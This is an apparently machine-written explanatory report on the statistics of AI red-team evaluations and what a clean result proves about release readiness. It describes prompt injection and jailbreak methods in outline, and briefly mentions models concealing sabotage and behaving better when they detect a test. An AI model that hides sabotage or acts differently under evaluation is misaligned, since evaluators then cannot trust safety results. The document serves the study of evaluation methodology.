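# Can one lab's red-team evaluation, with its attack design undisclosed, show that an AI model is ready for release?

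## What does a lab claim when it calls a model ready for release?

Red teaming means attacking an AI system to find out whether someone can make it do harm. The attackers may be employees, hired specialists, volunteers or other AI models, and the harm may be anything from abusive text to help with a cyberattack. Companies that build large AI models red-team them before release and report the results in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 is typical in that it presents pre-deployment evaluations sorted by area of risk.

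Every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a model, as Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, and presents them as evidence that the model is safe enough to deploy. A deployment-readiness claim is the statement that a model, together with its safeguards, is safe enough to release for a stated use. This claim goes well beyond any test result, and outside readers often have to judge it without knowing how the company designed the attacks.

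### From war games to success rates

The "red" in "red team" comes from Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers, using independent teams that attacked classified systems to find weaknesses to repair. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report that recommended red teaming for AI, describes it as a security practice in which experts or members of an organisation plan and carry out attacks on the organisation's own systems, within limits that prevent lasting damage, and sometimes a blue team responds.

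Red teaming in security was meant to find flaws, so a team that failed to break in had found nothing yet. AI developers now also use it to measure models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from qualitative findings, such as a weakness and how an attacker reaches it, to numbers, above all the attack success rate. This is the share of attack goals that the attackers achieve, under a stated number of attempts and a stated way of judging success. The two uses conflict because a low rate looks like a good result, but a weak red team also tends to produce low rates by missing flaws.

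Policymakers adopted the term "red teaming" before its meaning was settled. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" and required developers to share their results. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes the practice as partly a way to reassure the public, governments and investors.

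*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six publicly reported red-teaming exercises and surveyed 104 research papers. The exercises covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two generations of Anthropic's Claude, and a collection of models at the hacker conference DEF CON. The paper found no agreement on what red teaming covers, how to organise it or what counts as success. In two exercises, testing before release reportedly lasted six or seven months, while crowdworkers elsewhere spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some testers with a time limit kept returning to one area of risk because harmful outputs were easy to produce there. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Feffer and colleagues concluded that red teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators' worries "verges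 on security theater". They also cited an older warning from Wood and Duggan, in the security field, that red teaming "is not an audit" and that people who treat it as one risk hearing less about the vulnerabilities.

Six cases found by searching public reports are a small sample, and Feffer and colleagues grant that companies may do more privately. They also found that in every case red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods had missed. They therefore wanted companies to keep red teaming, and their criticism was about how much it could assure. That criticism is now partly out of date. In September 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Path to Astra*, that it had delayed parts of the development and release of its model GPT-6 Astra while it strengthened and tested protections, which is hard to reconcile with the view that testing is only for show.

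Researchers still dispute what AI red teaming should cover. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), including Feffer, argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that it should become a specialised branch of cybersecurity red teaming, partly so that testers also examine the ordinary software around a model. Majumdar and colleagues similarly worry that AI red teams focus too much on the model and too little on the system and the people using it. Readers of a system card therefore learn very little from the words "we red-teamed the model" unless the company adds details.

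### The parts of a test

The most important detail is the threat model. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, defines this as a description of the system being tested, the weaknesses that matter, and the circumstances and people that could expose them. CSET calls it the core design feature of a red-teaming exercise because it influences every other choice, and gives the example of a bank vault. A bank worried about burglars gives its red team lockpicks and rope, while a bank worried that someone could persuade an employee to open the vault gives its red team personnel files. Lockpicks would not help the second team and might expose it. If the team with the rope fails to open the vault, the bank has learned something about its defenses against burglars but almost nothing about whether an employee could be persuaded to open it.

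The same holds for software. One of CSET's examples is an office assistant that can read and send email. An outsider could hide instructions in a message to make the assistant forward private data. A company could test thoroughly for this attack and still know little about whether the assistant might wreck the company's servers by itself while working for a well-meaning user, because the attacker, the harm and the consequences are all different.

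Chouldechova and colleagues express the idea mathematically for jailbreaks, which are attacks that use prompts to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Their threat model has three components, (*s*, *D*, *C*). The criterion *s* determines which responses count as harmful, the distribution *D* determines which harmful goals attackers pursue and how often, and the conditions *C* cover the attackers' resources, information and constraints. An attack success rate estimates a probability defined by these three components. If one of them changes, the rate estimates a different probability, even if the model and the reported percentage stay the same.

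A threat model is the danger a team chooses to test for, and the attack design is how the team imitates that danger: who attacks, what they know, which attack categories they use, how many attempts they get and how they judge success. An attack category is a group of attacks that work in the same general way. Hiding instructions in a document that the model will read is one category, and putting a request into a cipher or a rarely used language is another. The attempt budget is the number of tries an attacker gets at each goal. It matters because succeeding once in a hundred tries is much easier than succeeding on a single try. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to how the model behaves, which many automated tools can't do. CSET notes that tools built like benchmarks run a fixed list of prompts, so they are convenient and quick but may be unable to test longer exchanges.

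A judge, which can be a person or a program, also has to read each response and score the attack as a success (1) or a failure (0). CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming resources and found that more than half of the evaluation tools used AI judges. None of the tools explicitly provided for human scoring, and their documentation didn't discuss how reliable the AI judges were. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the judge from the criterion *s*, which is what a company wants to know about, because the judge is often a highly imperfect stand-in for that criterion.

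The last question is who ran the test. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum of independence. In first-party evaluation the developer tests its own model, in second-party evaluation a contractor tests it, and in third-party evaluation the tester is independent of the developer. "External testing" in a system card could mean second-party or third-party evaluation.

### An invented example

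Suppose a lab is about to release a chat assistant. Its own red team makes 520 attempts to extract harmful help, 130 in each of four attack categories. The judge marks none as a success. The lab publishes these figures, withholds its methods, and concludes that the model is ready for release.

The lab and its numbers are invented, though the size is realistic: 520 is the number of prompts in AdvBench, a public benchmark that Kaur uses as a worked case. A test like this one, in which no attack succeeded, has a clean result. The lab's announcement runs together three statements that need quite different support:

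- These attacks failed.
- Attacks of this kind rarely succeed.
- The model is safe enough to release for this use.

Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial to draw the same distinctions. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Saying that survival was higher on the new treatment describes the people in the trial. Saying that the treatment would help future patients is an inference, which depends on whether the people in the trial resemble those patients. Saying that the treatment is better is an evaluation, because it also depends on side effects, perhaps on cost, and on whether three-year survival was the right thing to measure. Measuring survival accurately is not enough to establish the inference or the evaluation.

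### From failed attacks to rare success

"These attacks failed" describes the results of 520 attacks. It is the easiest of the lab's statements to defend, but it depends on the judge that scored the attacks. If the judge is a program that looks for set phrases, it may count an attack as failed when the model gave a harmful answer in unexpected wording. Because the lab withheld its methods, readers learn only that an unnamed judge scored all 520 attacks as failures.

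The claim that "attacks of this kind rarely succeed" includes attempts that nobody has made yet. To support it, the lab must define "this kind" and give some reason to treat its 520 attempts as a fair sample of it. Kaur lists three requirements for this kind of inference. The sample must be large enough for the harm in question, and whether 520 is enough depends on how rare that harm is. The test inputs must resemble the inputs the model will receive in deployment. And the model must pass because of a general property, not because it has learned to handle this particular set of prompts.

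Kaur adds that an observed harm rate depends on the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even when the model stays the same. The invented lab can therefore claim only that its model had an attack success rate of zero against a particular attacker, which the lab has declined to describe.

### From rare success to safe enough

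A company could know the true success rate of every attack and still not know whether to release a model, partly because the definition of a successful attack may not capture safety. Most jailbreaking studies, according to Chouldechova and colleagues, equate safety with refusing harmful requests, which is open to question. They give the deliberately silly example of a test that counts a response as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus". That definition is precise, but the resulting rate has no bearing on safety.

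The rest of the gap concerns things outside the model. For example, OpenAI wrote that it believed GPT-6 Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release" under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy for dangerous capabilities. This readiness claim is about the safeguards and covers only severe harm, judged by OpenAI's own standard of what is sufficient.

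OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) places Astra at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown security flaws and work out ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without step-by-step human guidance. Such a model is not harmless in itself, so the case for release has to rest heavily on the safeguards around it. For its own development and use of Astra, OpenAI lists stricter isolation and monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning. It also cites internal and external jailbreak testing as evidence that Astra is significantly more robust than its predecessor. That comparison is useful, but it doesn't establish how robust either model is.

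A model's readiness also depends on where and how it is used. Suppose attackers beat a different model one time in 50, and a monitoring program around it stops nine in ten of the successful attacks. If the monitor is equally good against all of them, one attempt in 500 does harm. That is one harmful event about every seven weeks at ten attempts a day, or 2,000 a day at a million attempts. A company might reasonably release the model at either volume if the harm is a rude reply, but probably shouldn't at either if it is usable help with a weapon. A model can therefore be ready for one use despite a mediocre red-team result, and a clean result may not be enough to make a model ready for another.

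Calling a model ready for release also requires a judgement about how much risk to accept. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes these company policies as protocols for keeping risk "at an acceptable level". No test can determine what level is acceptable. Two of Anthropic's system cards show the company making this judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic reported increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, including a greater capability for concealing sabotage, and said that none had reached a level that affected its deployment assessment. It then announced the release as "informed by" the testing, which is accurate because people used the test results to make the decision. Anthropic also had to decide that the risk was still acceptable for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, whose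 September 2026 card moved the assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

In safety-critical industries, the standard format for setting out such a decision is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A red-team result can be one piece of evidence in a safety case, alongside evidence about safeguards, monitoring and use, but it cannot replace the argument that connects them. The invented lab has published only one piece of evidence and a conclusion, so readers of its announcement cannot tell whether it has a good argument connecting the two.

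## What does a test with no successful attacks prove?

A test with no successful attacks is strong evidence against a high attack success rate but weak evidence against a low one. The lowest rate it gives strong evidence against depends mainly on the number of independent attempts. We assume for now that the invented lab's 520 failed attacks were independent and that the judge scored every one correctly, both of which favour the lab.

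### The rule of three

Let *p* be the true chance that an attack of the tested kind succeeds. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of all *n* attempts failing is 5%, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for small medical trials. For 520 attempts, the bound is 0.574%, or about one success in 174 attempts.

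The bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Here it gives 3/520, or 0.577%.

If the true rate were above the bound of 0.57%, fewer than one in twenty tests of this size would have no successful attacks. This is not the same as a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.57%. Nor is the bound an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero. But the lab's test can't comfortably rule out a rate of 0.57%, which would mean about 5,700 successful attacks a day at a million daily attempts.

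Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a medical example from 1983. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report then describes 167 patients who received a new agent without any such reaction. This doesn't show that the new agent is safer, because the rule of three puts the upper bound on its risk at 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one. If the two agents were equally dangerous, there would still be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients had a reaction.

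The lab's 0.57% also applies only to its own mixture of attacks. Each of its four attack categories had 130 attempts, so the upper bound for any one category is 2.3%, or one in 44. That figure is more relevant if attackers learn which category works best and use only that one.

The bound rises further if the judge misses some successful attacks. *Agentic Security* (2026) uses "sensitivity" for the chance that a judge flags a real success. If the lab's judge has a sensitivity of 90%, the bound rises from 0.57% to 0.64%, and at 50% it rises to 1.15%.

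Judges also mistake harmless responses for successful attacks. *Agentic Security* describes a test with many apparent jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that typical pattern-matching judges catch about 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flag 30% of harmless responses. Such a judge would almost certainly have flagged something among 520 harmless responses, so the invented lab must have used a stricter judge or reviewed the flags afterwards. Either choice could be sensible but could also throw out real successes. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight evaluators on identical model outputs and found that the choice of evaluator and cutoff could change the attack success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. The experiment used only two models and English prompts from one dataset, so it doesn't show how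 large the effect is in general.

### How often a bad model passes

The same formula gives the chance of false certification, which is a clean result from a model whose true rate of successful attacks is unacceptable. If one success in 1,000 attempts is unacceptable for the harm in question, and the model's true rate is exactly that, the chance that all 520 attacks fail is 0.999^520, or 59%. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 10,000, a model at that rate passes 95% of the time. At 1 in 100, it passes only 0.5% of the time, so the lab's test is quite good at catching problems that common.

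If 1 in 100 attacks would succeed, a lab needs 299 attempts to keep the chance of seeing no successes, and wrongly certifying the model, below 5%. The number of attempts needed grows about tenfold with each tenfold drop in the success rate, to 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000.

These percentages describe what happens when someone tests an unacceptable model. They don't give the chance that a model with a clean result is unacceptable. If a company built only acceptable models, every model that passed would be acceptable, however weak the test. To work out that chance for a particular model, a reader also needs a prior estimate of how likely it is to be unacceptable and the chance that an acceptable model would pass.

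### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of passing if the model is unacceptable, divided by the probability of passing if it is acceptable. Kaur, in her July 2026 preprint, sets the acceptable rate at half the unacceptable one because a 50% reduction is the improvement safety reports claim most often. With an unacceptable rate of 1 in 1,000, the unacceptable model passes 520 attempts 59% of the time and the acceptable one 77% of the time, so the ratio is 0.77.

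The odds before the test, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, give the odds after it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety. The table shows how the lab's clean result changes the view of someone who initially thought the model was equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable.

| Unacceptable success rate | Chance that an unacceptable model passes | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the model is unacceptable, starting from 50% |
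|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.073 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.97 | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 0.997 | 49.9% |

A test of 520 attempts is far too small for rare harms even if an acceptable model is defined as one that never fails, rather than one that fails at half the unacceptable rate. Under this stricter definition, the likelihood ratio equals the false certification rate, and the required sample sizes are about half as large. If an unacceptable model fails 1 in 1,000 attempts, a test with no successful attacks lowers the belief that the model is unacceptable to 37% instead of 44%.

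### How much evidence a release needs

How small the likelihood ratio must be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *L* be the cost of releasing an unacceptable model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Releasing has a lower expected cost than delaying when the probability that the model is unacceptable, multiplied by *L*, is no greater than the probability that it is acceptable. In other words, the odds that it is unacceptable must be at most 1/*L*. Since the odds after the test are the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, the ratio must be no greater than

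τ = 1 / (*L* × odds before the test).

Kaur considers a regulator who thinks a wrong release would be 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds. The threshold τ is then 0.01. If no attack succeeds, reaching that threshold takes 915 attempts when the unacceptable rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 when it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000.

The invented lab falls short even in the easiest case. Assuming even odds beforehand that the model is safe, and that a rate of 1 in 100 is unacceptable, its 520 attempts justify a release only if a wrong release is at most about 14 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 1,000, the limit is 1.3 times. Very few people would think a dangerous release is only 1.3 times as bad as an unnecessary delay.

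The starting odds matter as much as the costs. Suppose the lab initially puts the chance that its model is unacceptable at only 10%. With *L* still at 100, τ rises to 0.09, and 478 attempts are enough at a rate of 1 in 100. The lab would release the model and the regulator would hold it back, even though they agree on the test and the cost of a mistake.

Winkler and colleagues show that the conclusions drawn from a clean result depend heavily on starting beliefs. For the new contrast agent, they began with a distribution centred on the old agent's risk. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95th percentile for the new risk was 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the figure from the rule of three. They argue that analysts should use everything they know and report the whole range of uncertainty, because a deliberately cautious bound can distort a later decision. In their example, a newborn tested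 positive for a genetic disorder in a screening program that had previously given about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three for the test's false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at less than 2%, while their fuller analysis put it at about 5%.

The advice is sound, but it's harder to follow for an AI model than for a contrast agent, because the contrast agent has a long record from a similar product used in similar patients. A new model may have new abilities, and attackers change their methods. The lab also has an incentive to choose favourable starting odds. If it published the bound with the starting odds and costs it assumed, readers could substitute their own.

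### Harms too rare to test for

If there is a limit to how many attempts a lab can make, there is also a limit to how rare a harm it can certify against. Kaur states this as two theorems. Let *N* be the largest feasible number of independent attempts and *r* the acceptable rate as a fraction of the unacceptable one. The boundary lies at a rate of about

−ln τ / (*N* × (1 − *r*)).

Some feasible test can meet the threshold τ with a clean result if the harm is more common than this boundary, but no feasible test can if the harm is rarer, however varied the prompts. With 100,000 attempts and *r* at one half, the boundary is about 1 in 72,000 if a clean result must halve the odds, and about 1 in 11,000 if it must cut them a hundredfold. With 520 attempts and the same *r*, a clean result cannot cut the odds a hundredfold for harms rarer than about 1 in 57.

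A judge that also flags borderline answers will record more successes, which can make a category testable again. Kaur regards a more sensitive judge as the only way to move a category across the boundary without a larger test or different attacks. She doesn't claim to know which dangers are too rare to test for, because nobody has good data on how often models would help with, say, biological weapons. She concludes that if the true rate is below the boundary, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

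Software engineers ran into a similar limit on testing decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Running one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years.

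The limit can change, though. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, objected to readers who had taken a universal numerical limit from their own early paper on the problem. Cheaper computers had made much longer tests possible, and other doubts had become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the "oracle", which decides whether an output is correct, could be trusted. AI labs can expect the same, since automated attackers make 100,000 attempts affordable but a judge still has to score every response.

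### Eight public test suites

Kaur also checked eight widely used test suites against these standards and gave the sizes of five: XSTest (250 prompts), StrongREJECT (313), HarmBench (400), AdvBench (520) and a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. Seven of the eight have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of false certification below 5% when the failure rate is 1 in 100. None has the 2,995 needed when the rate is 1 in 1,000.

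The suites are worse for comparing models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a lab needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. It would detect such a drop 23% of the time with AdvBench and 59% of the time with SafetyBench. A lab could therefore have reasonable evidence that its new model's harm rate is below 1% but very little that the rate is half the previous model's.

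The audit is a calculation about sample sizes, not a ranking of the suites. Kaur uses only the number of prompts in each suite and assumes the same harm rates for all of them. The smallest suite, XSTest, measures whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests, and the largest, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur acknowledges that neither is designed to elicit harmful output, but she includes them because developers cite all eight suites to support the same kind of claim.

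### When one failure is weaker evidence than none

Kaur finds that a test with no successful attacks can be stronger evidence about a model than a test with exactly one, depending on what harm rate counts as unacceptable. For 520 attempts, the two results carry equal weight when that rate is about 1 in 750, and the clean result carries more when the rate is higher. At 1 in 500, a clean result divides the odds that the model is unacceptable by 1.7, while exactly one successful attack multiplies them by only 1.2. At 1 in 1,000, a clean result divides the odds by 1.3, and one successful attack multiplies them by 1.5.

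The result is correct but easy to misunderstand. When the unacceptable rate is above about 1 in 375, a single failure in 520 attempts is evidence that the model is *acceptable*. At 1 in 100, an unacceptable model would fail about five times and an acceptable one between two and three times, so a single failure is more likely to come from an acceptable model. Kaur says this in the body of the paper, but her abstract mentions only that a clean result can outweigh a failure. With 520 attempts, a single failure counts against the model and is outweighed by a clean result only when the unacceptable rate is between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

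The comparison also assumes that an acceptable model may fail half as often as an unacceptable one. If an acceptable model must never produce the harm, one confirmed failure shows that the model is unacceptable. Kaur treats whether the model can produce the output at all as a separate question. If a procedure wrongly reports a harmful output 1% of the time, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 100. A clean result barely changes those odds, because a model that has the capability but rarely shows it would usually pass too. For the most dangerous capabilities, whether the model can produce the output at all may matter more than how often it does.

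### Why related prompts count for less

So far this report has treated every attempt as independent, but test writers often produce prompts by rewording a smaller number of templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. In the extreme case described in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), all the prompts in a group always give the same result, so the whole group is worth one observation. *GYROval* (2026) explains that treating repeated measurements of one thing as independent is an error statisticians call pseudoreplication.

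The usual correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, to get an effective sample size. Here *m* is the number of prompts in each group, and ρ measures how closely results within a group agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for perfect agreement. If the lab wrote its 520 prompts as 20 groups of 26, and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 3.5. The effective sample size is then about 149 independent prompts, and the bound rises from 0.57% to about 2%.

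Kaur warns that this shortcut is only approximate and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary between families. For the same 20 families, the model gives a bound of 1.2%, which is lower than the shortcut's but still twice the original figure. If the true rate is 1 in 100, the chance of false certification rises from 0.5% to 8%. If all attacks within each family gave the same result, the lab would have only 20 observations and a bound of 14%.

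This problem is harder to fix when every attack fails, because the results don't vary and so contain no information about ρ. The lab would have to estimate ρ from another model on which some attacks succeed, or assume a cautious value. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that the standard correction could fail in simulations with grouped questions and small samples. Of the methods it compared, it recommends a Bayesian model that represents the groups directly. A reader who sees only "0 of 520" can't make any of these corrections.

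Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. The share of harmful responses is the rate that matters for deployment, because users receive individual responses.

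### Why an adaptive campaign is one trial

Kaur counts an expert attacker's whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains 100 messages, because each message is based on the model's last reply and so is not an independent attempt. A second trial needs a different person, or a fresh run of an automated attacker, starting without any knowledge from the first. She thinks the most likely way to misuse her method in a lab's favour is to count each message separately.

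Suppose the invented lab assigned one adaptive attacker to each of its four attack categories, and each attacker made 130 attempts. The lab then has four trials, and the 95% upper bound on the chance that an attacker's campaign succeeds is 53%. Readers can't tell whether the right figure is 0.57% or 53%, because the lab withheld the design.

A failed attempt by someone who nearly always breaks unsafe models is much more informative than the failure of one fixed prompt. Skilled attackers seem almost useless as evidence here only because the bound ignores their skill.

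### Discrimination

Kaur measures this by comparing how often a procedure succeeds against an unacceptable model with how often it succeeds against an acceptable one. The gap between those chances is the procedure's discrimination. CSET's bank vault can serve as an illustration. If a team of safecrackers opens 90% of badly built vaults and 10% of sound ones, it fails on 10% of the bad vaults and 90% of the sound ones, so one failure divides the odds that the vault is bad by nine. If each attempt from a fixed set of prompts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success against an unacceptable model and half that chance against an acceptable one, it would take about 4,400 attempts without a success to provide as much evidence.

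Suppose another team also opens 90% of bad vaults, but opens 85% of sound ones. It fails on 10% of bad vaults and 15% of sound ones, so one failure divides the odds that a vault is bad by only 1.5. Five independent failures divide them by 7.6, which is still less than a single failure by the more discriminating team. To reach the regulator's threshold of 0.01, the more discriminating team needs three failures in a row and the other needs twelve.

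Kaur's percentages are illustrative and don't come from a real red team, but they show why a high attack success rate against other models isn't enough to make a failed attack strong evidence. A lab might say that its attackers broke 90% of earlier models, but if many of those models were acceptable by the lab's own standard, the attackers' failure to break the new one is weak evidence that it is acceptable.

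### Positive controls

A lab can learn how often its procedure would catch an unsafe model only by testing the procedure on a model known to be unsafe, called a positive control. It must use the same people, tools, limit on attempts and judge. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. According to Kaur, AI labs routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them.

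A red team needs to attack the control enough times to estimate its success rate precisely. If it breaks the control in nine of ten campaigns, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 61%. If it also breaks 10% of acceptable models, one failed campaign against the tested model might then divide the odds that the model is unacceptable by only 2.3, instead of the nine implied by a 90% success rate.

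The control also has to be unsafe in a relevant way. A model with no safeguards may be so easy to break that success against it is weak evidence that the team would find a subtle flaw. Some models may also behave better when they detect a test, in which case the control would make the procedure look better at telling unsafe models from acceptable ones than it is. Measuring how often the procedure succeeds against an acceptable model is harder still, because someone first has to establish that a model is acceptable. When nobody can estimate that rate, Kaur suggests using an upper limit for it, which gives a cautious figure for the strength of the evidence.

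### Limits of the calculation

Kaur's paper is a preprint by a single author at APIsec Research Labs. It contains at least one error, a table caption that describes two results as differing by two orders of magnitude when the table gives 3.17 and 2.92. The central formulas don't depend on that caption, and recalculating the figures this section takes from them gives the same results. Kaur calls the mathematics elementary and traces the bound for zero events to 1983. Her contribution is applying it to claims about AI safety.

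The harm rates are assumptions. Published estimates for frontier models are scarce, and Kaur says her broad conclusions about rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are more reliable than her exact percentages. She also assumes in her theorems that the number of attempts needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the harm. She says the theorems would be undermined if adaptive attackers needed fewer attempts, which they might, and she calls this the most important open question for both theorems.

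A larger sample does not help if the test omits the kinds of attack that would succeed. If a model fails only in a language that the test never uses, or against an attack category that the lab left out, the bound on the attack success rate is correct for the kinds of attack tested but cannot predict how often the omitted ones would succeed.

Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. But the real requests came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks match real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could show this, and thinks building one should take priority over enlarging the existing benchmarks.

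## What do lab reports leave out about their attacks, and what can a reader then not infer?

Large labs disclose far more about their attacks than the invented lab did, but the amount varies between documents, even for the same model. In its short safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI calls the model more robust than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't say how many attacks its testers made, how many tries they had or who judged the results.

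The overview refers readers to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which says much more about the attacks. The card describes two kinds of jailbreak test. The first uses a fixed set of prompts about biological, violent and cybersecurity harms. Attacker models wrote these prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half come from an attacker that OpenAI kept out of Astra's training, to check that Astra had not just learned to resist one attacker's methods. The second test uses adaptive attackers in conversations of several messages. OpenAI reports the results of this test by attempt budget, and Astra passes at a budget of *n* only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the *n* attacks.

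A separate research paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), describes one of OpenAI's attackers, a language model the company trained to attack other models, largely through prompt injection. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions that conflict with what the developer or user wants. A direct injection comes from the user in the chat, while an indirect one is in something the model reads as it works, such as a web page or a file.

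The table compares what the three documents disclose about the attacks.

| | Safety overview | System card | GPT-Red paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Internal and external testers, automated attackers | GPT-Red and other attacker models, adaptive attackers from internal exercises, an outside company | One model trained to attack |
| Attacker's knowledge | Not stated | Adaptive attackers see the model's answers | Usually the user's latest message and the text to be replaced, plus a limited number of test queries |
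| Attempt budget | Not stated | Results for a range of budgets, including 1, 10 and 15 attempts in the outside test | Success rate plotted against the number of queries |
| Attack categories | Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Fixed and multi-message jailbreaks, direct and indirect prompt injection | Direct and indirect prompt injection, jailbreaks |
| Judge | Not stated | For adaptive jailbreaks, the criterion is whether an answer could meaningfully help with a harmful request | AI judges, with programs and AI models also checking that each attack is valid |
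| Counts | None for attacks | 1,810 attacks in the outside test | Share of test cases with at least one success |

A reader of all three learns a good deal about how OpenAI attacks its models. But the paper, which dates from July, describes the attacker OpenAI used in training GPT-5.6, not the Astra test. OpenAI says in the overview that it tested Astra with its "latest" automated attackers.

### Anthropic, Google and the older record

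Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, a news report on the card, gives two of its results. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by Gray Swan, a company that builds red-teaming tools, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the number of scenarios as well as the 0% attack success rate, because readers need both to calculate an upper bound. Zero successes in 129 scenarios gives a 95% upper bound of 2.3%, provided the scenarios are independent. That is a good result for a browser assistant, but it falls well short of showing immunity.

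The technology news site VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclosed about prompt injection for an older set of models. OpenAI gave benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 but didn't show how success changed with repeated attempts. OpenAI has since started reporting this, as the Astra card shows. Google called Gemini 3 its most secure model yet and reported improvements over earlier models, but didn't give absolute success rates for each place an attack could enter. A reader can't tell from a relative improvement alone whether a halved success rate fell from 40% to 20% or from 0.4% to 0.2%.

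Google DeepMind did explain part of its reasoning elsewhere, in a November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro that describes how it chose which chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios to worry about. It drew on published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement, and it called the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain. This helps a reader understand the threat model, but it doesn't show how hard anyone tried to make the model fail.

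Kaur reviewed nine earlier documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published between 2023 and May 2025, and found only one measure of harm with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. None of the documents included how closely the results of related prompts agreed, which a reader needs to calculate the effective sample size. She calls the review preliminary, and it stops before the 2026 cards, so it can't show how common the problem is now.

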